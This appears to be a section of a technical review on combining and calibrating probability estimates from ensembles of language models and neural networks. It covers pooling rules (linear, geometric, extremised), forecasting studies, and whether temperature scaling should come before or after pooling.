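*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) introduced MUSE, which pools only some of the available predictions and selects them separately for each yes-or-no question. Each model answers ten times, and the share of "yes" answers is its estimated probability of "yes". MUSE then resamples each model's ten answers 100 times to get slightly different estimates.

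The greedy version of MUSE sorts the predictions by their distance from 0.5 and starts with the most confident. It adds the others in order, and after each addition it measures disagreement by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the selected predictions and their mean. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, MUSE stops at the first prediction that would raise the disagreement by more than a set tolerance. It then averages the selected predictions. A "conservative" version adds the average entropy of the selected predictions to the disagreement and keeps adding predictions only while the total falls.

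Starting with the most confident prediction is risky when models are overconfident. If a model repeats one answer ten times, all its resampled estimates are 0 or 1, so they rank first and agree with each other. The minimum subset size in the main experiments was 20, so one such model could apparently fill the whole subset. Selecting for agreement also loses some of the benefit of pooling, because the gain in Brier score equals the variance among the members.

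Kruse and colleagues tested four open models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2 7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, and used hospital records to predict diagnoses, long stays and deaths in hospital. The table covers TruthfulQA and three of the diagnoses. It compares greedy MUSE on all four models with the best single model on each measure and with the models' average, all using sampled answers.

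| Task | ECE, best model | ECE, average model | ECE, MUSE | Brier, best model | Brier, average model | Brier, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.188 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.303 | 0.477 | 0.407 |
| Heart attack | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.255 | 0.301 | 0.244 |
| High blood lipids | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.382 | 0.291 |
| Lupus | 0.037 | 0.225 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.192 | 0.225 |

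On all four tasks, MUSE's ECE was lower than the average model's but higher than the best model's. Its Brier score was better than the best model's only for heart attacks. For lupus, its Brier score was worse than the average model's. An equal-weight average of the same four predictions cannot score worse than the average model, so MUSE's selection hurt its score there.

The paper presents the TruthfulQA result more favourably. With only the two strongest models, MUSE had an AUROC of 0.72 for separating true from false answers and an ECE of 0.38. Kruse and colleagues compare this with the 32-billion model's AUROC of 0.73 and ECE of 0.57, but those figures come from scoring the likelihood of "yes" and "no". Sampling ten answers from the same model gave an AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.19, so the ensemble ranked answers better than sampling did but was worse calibrated.

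A plain average was better calibrated than the best model at predicting deaths in hospital, with an ECE of 0.023 against 0.033. But some of the paper's figures for plain averages cannot be right. For hospital stays of a week or more, it reports a Brier score of 0.078 for the average of all models, while the four models' own sampled scores average 0.361. Averaging can lower that by at most 0.25, the largest possible variance of probabilities, so the average of all models could not score below 0.111.

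### Training a small model on the answers

Calib-n doesn't pool the answers at all. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, use several models' answers to estimate how likely each one is to be right. Every model keeps its own answer, so accuracy doesn't change. The steps are:

1. Several language models answer the same training questions, about 2,000 for most datasets.
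2. Another language model compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong.
3. A small BERT model reads the question paired with each model's answer. It has one output per model, the probability that this model's answer is right, and it trains on the labels with log loss.
4. For a new question, all the models answer again, and BERT gives each answer a probability.

BERT can learn that answers that contradict each other are less likely to be right. To find out how much this matters, Xia and colleagues also trained a version called Calib-1, which is given only one model's answers. Both versions need only text from the large models. The table gives averages over five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters on Natural Questions.

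| Prompt | ECE, model's own probability | ECE, Calib-1 | ECE, Calib-n | Brier, model's own probability | Brier, Calib-1 | Brier, Calib-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.422 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.404 | 0.227 | 0.221 |
| Question, with a request for confidence | 0.435 | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.421 | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.383 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.396 | 0.230 | 0.228 |
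| Few-shot examples | 0.266 | 0.126 | 0.078 | 0.320 | 0.237 | 0.220 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled answers. Adding the other models' answers improved the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.017 and helped most with few-shot prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best calibrated of the five on those prompts, the ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.105 with Calib-1 and to 0.081 with Calib-n.

Xia and colleagues also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the small model already predicts well. Across all their models, datasets and prompts, Calib-1 with focal loss did best in the most comparisons, ahead of every version of Calib-n. So agreement between models helps in some settings, but a better loss on one model's answers can help as much.

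Part of the gain comes from lower confidence. A model that is right 35% of the time already gets a Brier score of 0.23 if its confidence is always 35%. Calib-n also needs retraining when a model in the group changes, because its small model learns patterns specific to each one.

### What a weaker member does

Suppose two models answer questions with two options and always give their choice a probability of 0.95. Model A is right 80% of the time and model B 60%, and their errors are independent. They choose the same answer on 56% of the questions, and that answer is right 86% of the time. On the other 44%, an equal average of their probabilities gives each option 0.50, so the ensemble can only guess.

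| Forecast | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Equal weights | 70% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Adding the weaker model, B, cuts the ECE by two thirds because its disagreement identifies the questions on which A is less reliable. With equal weights, B also outvotes A often enough to lower accuracy by ten points, and the Brier score does not improve. With three times B's weight, A always determines the answer, and B only adjusts the confidence. The remaining ECE comes almost entirely from the questions on which both models agree with 95% confidence but are right 86% of the time, and no weights can correct that overconfidence.

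The weights have to reflect each model's measured skill. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) points out that overconfident models can skew an equal average, but weighting models by their confidence can make the skew worse. When Kruse and colleagues gave more weight to low-entropy predictions, ECE on TruthfulQA rose in all six comparisons.

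### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is a useful test because each model states a probability that an event will happen. These probabilities can be combined without reconciling the models' vocabularies, then scored against the outcome. The ECE in these studies usually compares the stated probability of "yes" with how often events happened, so both underconfidence and overconfidence increase it.

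*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The study divided them into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of forecasters that had predicted the same events. In each group, it formed pairs from the weaker models, 1,121 pairs in all, and compared them with the model that had the best Brier score. It combined each pair's forecasts with an equal average and with a weighted sum, fitting the weights on half of the forecasts and testing them on the other half.

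| Share of pairs that did at least as well as | Equal average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both members, Brier score | 66% | 96% |
| Both members, ECE | 42% | 63% |
| The group's best model, Brier score | 6% | 28% |
| The group's best model, ECE | 24% | 69% |

An equal average usually had a better Brier score than its better member, but it was better calibrated than both members less than half the time. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights matched or beat the best model's Brier score. Peng and colleagues identified those pairs by their test scores, so a user who had to choose a pair in advance would do worse. Larger ensembles helped little, as the number of successful groups was 12 with three members and 11 with four or five.

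The learned weights need not sum to one, so they also rescale the forecasts. One successful pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weighted 0.52, with Mistral Large, weighted 0.14, so its forecasts could never exceed 0.66. Its Brier score was 0.148, compared with 0.177 for the group's best model, Claude 3 Opus. To check how much of the improvement came from rescaling, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model matched the group's best model in seven groups but matched the best pair in only two, so rescaling does not explain all of the gain from combining models.

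Rescaling can help because models' forecasts tend to be too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts of about 0.6 for events whose true probability is nearer 0.85. Averaging such forecasts does not remove the caution, which may partly explain why equal averages did not reliably improve calibration in Peng and colleagues' test. Models also differ more in calibration than in overall skill. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), their Brier scores lay between 0.18 and 0.22, while their ECEs ranged from below 0.05 to 0.2.

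Other studies find moderate gains over the best single model. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested models on 4,974 questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, and an optimised pool of models scored 0.0873, about 8% lower. A calibrated forecast from an outside source did better than both, scoring 0.0757.

The choice of members can matter more than their number. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored all 101 permitted combinations of four commercial and open models and one they had fine-tuned for forecasting. The best used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster alone, but leaving it out lowered the score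 the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

The 1.7 points correspond to only about 0.012 in log loss, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on. They did not report ECE. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* turns the same idea into a selection rule that adds the model whose predictions, together with those of the models already chosen, carry the most information about the right answer.

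Learned weights can also mislead if the models already know the outcomes of the questions used to fit them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Across the main dataset, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small local ones, but the gap was only 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training data ended. Weights fitted to older questions may therefore be too high for models that saw the outcomes in training. Even so, a logistic regression fitted to 160 older questions and tested on 94 that no model could have seen had a better Brier score than every single model and every unweighted pool, so weights learned from partly contaminated questions were still useful.

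## Rules for pooling the members' probabilities

Most of the ensembles described so far average their members' probabilities, and a few use votes, maxima or learned weights. The choice of rule makes little difference when the members nearly agree, but when one member is almost certain and the others are not, the pooled probability can be 0.60 under one rule and above 0.99 under another.

### One example under each rule

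Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed answer is right. Let *p<sub>m</sub>* be the probability that member *m* gives to "yes", and let the weights *w<sub>m</sub>* sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted average

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sum_m w_m p_m.$$

The geometric pool is easiest to describe in log-odds. These are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The pool averages the members' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

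$$\bar\ell = \sum_m w_m \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}, \qquad p_{\text{geometric}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\ell}}.$$

Suppose two members with equal weights give 0.99 and 0.60. The linear pool gives 0.795. The log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41, which average 2.50, so the geometric pool gives 0.924.

Extremising pushes the pooled probability further from one half by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

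$$p_{\text{extremised}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\bar\ell}}.$$

A factor below 1 pulls the pool towards one half instead, which is called anti-extremising. With *M* equally weighted members, a factor of *M* sums their log-odds. This gives the product pool, which multiplies the members' odds. For questions with several options, extremising raises the pooled probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to sum to one, which is temperature scaling with temperature 1/γ.

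The remaining rules are simpler. The median is the middle probability, or the average of the middle two. A trimmed pool drops the highest and lowest probabilities and averages the rest. A majority vote is the share of members that give "yes" a probability above 0.5. The table applies every rule to the two members above and to a group of five that includes them.

| Rule | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.99, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 |
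|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.795 | 0.628 |
| Linear pool, half weight for the 0.99 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Geometric pool | 0.924 | 0.739 |
| Geometric pool, half weight for the 0.99 | 0.858 | 0.656 |
| Median | 0.795 | 0.600 |
| Trimmed pool | – | 0.617 |
| Majority vote | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Extremised geometric pool, γ = 1.5 | 0.977 | 0.826 |
| Product pool | 0.993 | 0.995 |

A near-certain member has far more influence on the geometric pool than on the linear pool. If the first of the two members gives 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the linear pool rises only from 0.795 to 0.80, but the geometric pool rises from 0.924 to 0.992. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a similar example, in which geometric pooling of 0.999 and 0.5 yields about 0.97. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) points out that if any member gives an option exactly zero, the geometric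 pool does too.

The geometric pool's shift toward the near-certain member helps if that member has relevant information and the member at 0.5 has none, but it hurts if the near-certain member is only overconfident. In the two-member example, the geometric pool has a lower expected log loss than the linear pool only if such near-certain answers are right more than 87% of the time. One extreme member can also change the pooled answer. If three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20, the linear pool gives 0.46, so the answer is "no", while the geometric pool gives 0.65, so the answer is "yes".

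### The same evidence or different evidence

Whether a rule gives the right probability depends on why the members differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which common rules are exact for two members and checks them by simulation.

The linear pool is exact when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. For example, suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is true with probability 0.30 if the question means the English city and 0.80 if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim is true with probability 0.55. Paraphrases that resolve an ambiguous question in different ways fit this case.

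Members may also have the same evidence and differ only by noise. Suppose the evidence justifies log-odds of 3, a probability of 0.95, but two prompt wordings shift one model's log-odds to 1 and 5, giving probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99. The geometric pool recovers 0.95 without extremising, because the shifts cancel. The linear pool gives 0.86, because near the upper limit of 1 a downward shift in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal upward shift.

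When members have different evidence, their pooled probability should be more confident than any average of their probabilities. Suppose one model sees an image and another sees the accompanying text, both start from even odds, and each arrives at a calibrated 0.8. If the image and text are independent given the truth, the models' odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.8. The product pool, which here is the geometric pool with an extremising factor of 2, is exact.

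Overconfidence reduces the right extremising factor. If both models had stated twice the log-odds that their evidence justified, the plain geometric pool would be exact, because averaging halves each model's log-odds and adds the results. If *M* members have independent evidence and each exaggerates its log-odds by a factor *k*, the right factor is *M*/*k*. If they all have the same evidence, it is 1/*k*, which is below 1 when the members are overconfident, so the pool needs anti-extremising.

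Tammet and colleagues also measured how much higher the log loss per question is with the wrong rule than for a forecaster that knows the true probability.

| Where the two probabilities come from | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence, calibrated | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

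The losses are in bits. The geometric pool never has the highest loss of the three, while the product pool has a high loss whenever its conditions fail. Accuracy would not show these differences, because with two equally weighted members and a yes-or-no question, all three rules choose "yes" exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

Partly shared evidence is harder to handle. In another simulation, the two models shared one observation and each had one of its own. The best single factor was 1.2, but it left an extra loss of 0.044 bits because the right adjustment depended on what the models had observed in each case.

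Researchers have also compared the rules' formal properties, but these do not settle the choice. If every member updates on the same new evidence by Bayes' rule, the geometric pool gives the same result whether it pools before or after the update. Suppose the members at 0.99 and 0.60 both receive evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". The geometric pool gives 0.75 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.49 if it pools first and 0.62 if the members update first. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a different advantage of the linear pool. The linear pool's probability for an option depends only on the members' probabilities for that option, not on how they divide the remaining probability among the other options.

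### When extremising helps

Extremising comes from research on human forecasters. Satopää and colleagues (2014) proposed a model in which one parameter sets how far to push the pooled log-odds away from zero. Baron and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Peng and colleagues, gave two reasons for extremising. The limits of the probability scale compress forecasts towards the middle, and each forecaster has only part of the available information. Extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments in both 2014 studies.

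*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, for a close relative of the geometric pool, extremising the pooled probability slightly (moving it away from one half) is more likely to improve it than to worsen it on any non-trivial problem. The right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information they share, the less extremising is appropriate and the more often anti-extremising is appropriate instead.

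One half is not always the right point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of an average forecast of 0.30 for rain where the usual chance is 0.20. The forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the pool should move up. If ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the log-odds of the usual chance, the corrected formula is

$$\ell_{\text{pool}} = \ell_0 + \gamma(\bar\ell - \ell_0).$$

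With γ = 1.5, the forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.36. Pushing away from one half would lower it to 0.22.

These arguments assume that forecasters are calibrated and have partly separate information, but the members of an ensemble of tuned language models usually meet neither condition. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) shows that a pool can be overconfident when the pooling method treats language models as more independent than they are. The paper's method estimates each model's reliability from unlabelled answers, then computes the probability of each answer from the models' votes. The pool was right 76.9% of the time, 2.0 points more than the best single model, but its average confidence was 99.1%. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence would predict. When five voters who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions all agree, the probability that they are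 right is 0.999 (odds of 4<sup>5</sup> to 1) if their errors are independent, but only 0.80 if they always vote alike.

Forecasting systems that search the web are better candidates for extremising because separate runs can find different evidence. Language models' forecasts also tend to be too cautious. The extremising factor should therefore be fitted to labelled data. This is a form of recalibration, which raises the question of whether to recalibrate before or after pooling.

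### Comparisons on language models

The simpler rules perform about equally well for repeated forecasts by one system. Alur and colleagues pooled ten forecasts per question and got a Brier score of 0.1140 from the mean, 0.1142 from a trimmed mean and 0.1138 from the median. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five forecasts lowered one model's Brier score from 0.1655 to 0.1610 and its ECE from 0.065 to 0.060 on 965 questions. The model was trained with the Brier score as its reward, so pooling had less overconfidence to remove than it would in most tuned models.

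Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared linear and geometric pools of up to five runs of a forecasting agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run searched the web separately. Linear pooling improved on a single run, and geometric pooling did slightly better still. Murphy also tried shrinking the pooled probability towards one half when the runs disagreed, but cross-validation favored no shrinkage. Having a language model read all the runs' reasoning and write a final forecast did worse than a plain average.

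Differences between the rules were larger when the members were overconfident classifiers. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt template, the few-shot examples or both for Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model. They compared the mean, a majority vote and the renormalised maximum, described earlier for few-shot ensembles. Averaged over the 16 ensembles they report on a political-statement dataset and a hate-speech dataset, the ECE was 0.30 without pooling, 0.30 with the vote, 0.26 with the mean and 0.20 with the maximum. In every ensemble, the maximum had the lowest ECE of the three rules and the vote the highest.

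Their majority vote barely changed the ECE because it averages only the probabilities of the members that chose the winning answer. In the five-member example, it would drop the member at 0.30 and report 0.71, ignoring the disagreement that should have lowered the confidence. The ECE values are doubtful, though. On a two-class task, Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.91 at 95% accuracy, which is impossible if confidence refers to the chosen class, since that confidence is at least 0.5. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the size of the gains.

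A more cautious rule also helped agents that estimate their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) took the lower of two probabilities, one stated before a task and one after it. Compared with using the later estimate alone, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.31 for a Claude model. Prompting the second agent to look for faults worked even better. Like the renormalised maximum, the minimum lowers confidence only where the estimates differ, and it would make calibrated members underconfident.

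### What to pool in free text

For free-text answers, the user can pool next-token probabilities, groups of answers or stated confidences, and each choice changes the result.

Pooling next-token probabilities and pooling the probabilities of complete answers can give different results. Suppose one model gives "Port" a probability of 0.9 and then "Moresby" 0.9, while another gives each word 0.1. The complete answer has a probability of 0.81 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, so the linear pool gives 0.41. Averaging word by word gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The linear pool of complete answers is higher because, after "Port", it gives more weight to the model that gave "Port" the higher probability.

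Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same problem with geometric pools. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who are both. Pooling token by token favoured generic continuations such as "a great guy", whose first words are likely under both prompts. Probabilities from a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.96 with those from pools of complete answers and 0.09 with those from token-by-token pools.

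Exact pooling over every possible text is infeasible, so Chan and colleagues approximate it. They extend several candidate answers in parallel, weight each by its pooled probability, and repeatedly replace unlikely candidates with copies of likely ones. They work in bytes instead of tokens, so they can combine models with different vocabularies. In tests with instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Phi models, geometric pools and pools that take the minimum probability beat linear pools on most tasks, including mathematics and database queries. There was no gain on MMLU.

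Chan and colleagues scored each pool by the average probability it gave the correct answer. An equal-weight linear pool's score equals the average of its members' scores. A geometric pool can score higher when members agree on the right answer and differ on the wrong ones. If two members both give the right answer 0.6 and split the rest between two wrong answers as 0.3 and 0.1, in opposite orders, the geometric pool gives the right answer 0.63. But the same arithmetic raises confidence in a wrong answer that both members favour. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show which rule is better calibrated.

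The geometric pool's veto becomes a practical problem when the members' probabilities come from groups of sampled answers. In the earlier example of three models asked for Australia's capital, the second model answered Canberra ten times out of ten. Its share for every other city is zero, so the geometric pool gives Canberra 100%, while the linear pool gives it 60%. Adding one to every count before calculating the shares lowers the geometric figure to 55%. The geometric result is a poor confidence score because it depends this much on an arbitrary correction, which the linear pool doesn't need.

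Grouping mistakes also affect the geometric pool more than the linear pool. Suppose two models each give Canberra a probability of 0.9, but one splits this into 0.8 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "It's Canberra", and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 0.90 whether the user merges the two wordings before or after pooling. The geometric pool gives 0.90 if the user merges them before pooling and 0.85 if afterwards.

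Stated confidences need limits as well, because a confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds. Murphy restricts submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98. Such a limit caps the influence of any one near-certain member.

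## Recalibrating before or after pooling

A user with some labelled questions can recalibrate an ensemble by temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a number *T*. Values of *T* above 1 lower the model's confidence, and values below 1 raise it. The user can apply the temperature to each member before averaging or to the average itself. Calibrating the members first leaves their linear pool underconfident unless they always give the same probabilities.

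### Why calibrated members make a cautious pool

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

For yes-or-no questions, the result follows from the calibration score of Rahaman and Thiery, which pooling lowers by twice the variance among the members' predictions. Calibrated members all start from zero, so the pool's score is

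$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_m w_m\,(p_m-\bar p)^2\Bigr].$$

This is negative, meaning that the pool is underconfident, unless the members give the same probability on every question.

For example, two calibrated forecasters might have separate evidence, like the two models in the previous section, one of which saw an image and the other its accompanying text. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset and each forecaster has a clue that is right 80% of the time, each gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. When both give 0.8, the right probability is 16/17, or about 0.94.

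| Forecasts for "yes" | Share of questions | Average | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The pool is right on 80% of the questions if it guesses when the forecasters disagree, but its average confidence is 0.70. Its ECE is therefore 0.10, while each forecaster alone has an ECE of zero. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the pool's log-odds and gives the right probability in every row. The Brier score is 0.160 for one forecaster, 0.131 for the pool and 0.118 for the corrected pool.

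Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the pooled probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The user fits the distribution's two parameters to labelled data. If both parameters are 1, the pooled probability stays the same. If both are 3, a pooled probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94, and if both are 0.5, it becomes 0.70, so the method can correct both underconfident and overconfident pools. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends this work from events to quantities, such as the next day's maximum temperature.

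Pooling does preserve a weaker kind of calibration. Wu and Gales prove that if each member's average probability for every option matches how often that option is right, the pool's does too. In the example, the pool gives "yes" an average probability of 0.5, and "yes" is right half the time, so this check would not detect the pool's underconfidence.

### Four procedures

Rahaman and Thiery compare four ways of combining the two steps:

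| Procedure | Temperatures to fit | Labelled data | Can scaling change the pool's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | None | None | – |
| Calibrate each member, then pool | One per member | Some for each member, possibly on different questions | Yes |
| Pool, then calibrate | One for the pool | Questions that every member has answered | No |
| Fit both together | One shared by all members, chosen to give the pool the lowest loss | Questions that every member has answered | Yes |

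Scaling the members before pooling can change the pool's answer, whereas scaling the pool itself cannot, because it keeps the options in the same order. In the earlier example of three members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20, the linear pool's answer is "no". With a shared temperature of 2, the members' probabilities become 0.91, 0.33 and 0.33, which average 0.53, so the answer becomes "yes". Such changes are usually rare. In Wu and Gales's experiments with image classifiers, scaling the members before pooling changed the accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points.

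The order matters less for a geometric pool, because dividing every member's logits by one shared temperature and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and dividing afterwards.

Whichever procedure is used, no member should have been trained on the labelled questions. When Rahaman and Thiery fitted the temperature on the training images, calibration did not improve. Holding out questions is easy for an ensemble of prompts, which needs no training, but for adapters it takes examples away from a training set that may already be small. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested a compromise in which each member has a different held-out set and shares half of it with one neighbour and the other half with another. Each pair of neighbours can then be tested together on examples that neither was trained on.

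### What the comparisons found

Rahaman and Thiery tested most of these procedures on networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 image dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| One network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Pool only | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Calibrate each network, then pool | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
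| Pool, then calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the networks before pooling more than doubled the pool's ECE. The calibrated networks had an average confidence of about 71%. The pool's average confidence can't be higher than that, but the pool was right on 78% of the images. Without scaling, the networks' overconfidence partly offset the drop in confidence from pooling, so the plain pool was better calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature for the pool was below 1 in all their experiments, which means that pooling had lowered confidence too far.

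The problem is worse if the members are already underconfident, as networks trained with mixup data augmentation tend to be. Rahaman and Thiery also trained such networks on small samples of five image datasets, and pooling raised the ECE on all five. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.054 for one network to 0.178 for the pool, and fitting a temperature to the pool then lowered it to 0.021. Without a fitted temperature, adding members made calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen, although the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Wen and colleagues (2020) studied the same interaction in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*.

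Wu and Gales found smaller differences on CIFAR-100. They trained ensembles of four kinds of network and fitted the temperatures to minimise ECE on held-out images.

| Network | ECE, pool only | ECE, scale members, then pool | ECE, pool, then scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

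Scaling after pooling was only slightly better than scaling before it. But the temperatures used before pooling were probably chosen to calibrate the pool, because Wu and Gales's plots show that pools of individually calibrated networks are underconfident. If so, scaling before pooling here resembles jointly fitting a separate temperature for each member. The experiment also shows that minimising ECE directly can make the probabilities worse. For DenseNet-100, scaling after pooling improved the ECE but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature by log loss, a proper score, avoids rewarding this trade-off.

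Lobacheva and colleagues found that applying a temperature before averaging was usually slightly better than applying it afterwards. They gave all members one shared temperature, chosen to minimise the pool's loss, so they were comparing joint fitting with scaling after pooling. Their result is consistent with that of Rahaman and Thiery, who also found that these two procedures perform about equally well.

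Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared individual with joint temperatures on four kinds of data. They used four networks each for images and chemical compounds, and eight each for forest types and news articles. The table shows the pool's ECE when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | No scaling | One temperature per member | One shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
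| Chemical compounds | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest types | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Topics of news articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Calibrating each member separately worsened the pool's calibration on three of the four tasks and doubled its ECE on news articles. A shared temperature helped on images but left the ECE on news articles unchanged. On chemical compounds, both kinds of scaling made the results worse. The text classifier was a small recurrent network, which is very different from a tuned language model. In a separate check, fitting a shared temperature before pooling gave nearly the same results as fitting one afterwards.

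They also found that stopping all members when the pool's loss stopped improving gave a lower log loss and error rate than stopping each member at its own best point. The members trained for longer and became worse calibrated individually, but the pool's calibration improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth. Temperature scaling then brought no significant benefit. This stopping rule could be useful for LoRA ensembles, whose members quickly overfit small datasets.

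Averaging several models sometimes improves calibration more than temperature scaling does. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune, 2022) compared the two on seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a column would buckle or where a crack would run. Averaging ten networks consistently improved calibration, whereas temperature scaling helped comparatively little. A possible reason is that one temperature pushes every prediction in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Averaging changes each prediction according to how much the networks disagree about it.

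### How much labelled data a temperature needs

Fitting one temperature takes little data, but the data must include examples the pool gets wrong. With Fredsgaard and Schmidt's smallest held-out set, 50 images or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their jointly scaled pool had an average log loss of 0.54, compared with 0.13 without scaling. The pool misclassified only about 4% of images, so a sample of 50 has roughly a 13% chance of containing no errors. In that case, log loss on the sample is lowest as the temperature approaches zero, which makes the pool certain of every prediction. Rahaman and Thiery also used 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images, but their pool got about 29% of images wrong, and scaling lowered its ECE from 0.139 to 0.049 on average, though the result varied considerably with the choice of the 50 images.

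The temperature should be refitted when members are added. Wu and Gales found that the best temperature for a pool was always lower than the best temperature for its members. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the log loss sometimes rose as the ensemble grew if a fixed temperature was applied after averaging.

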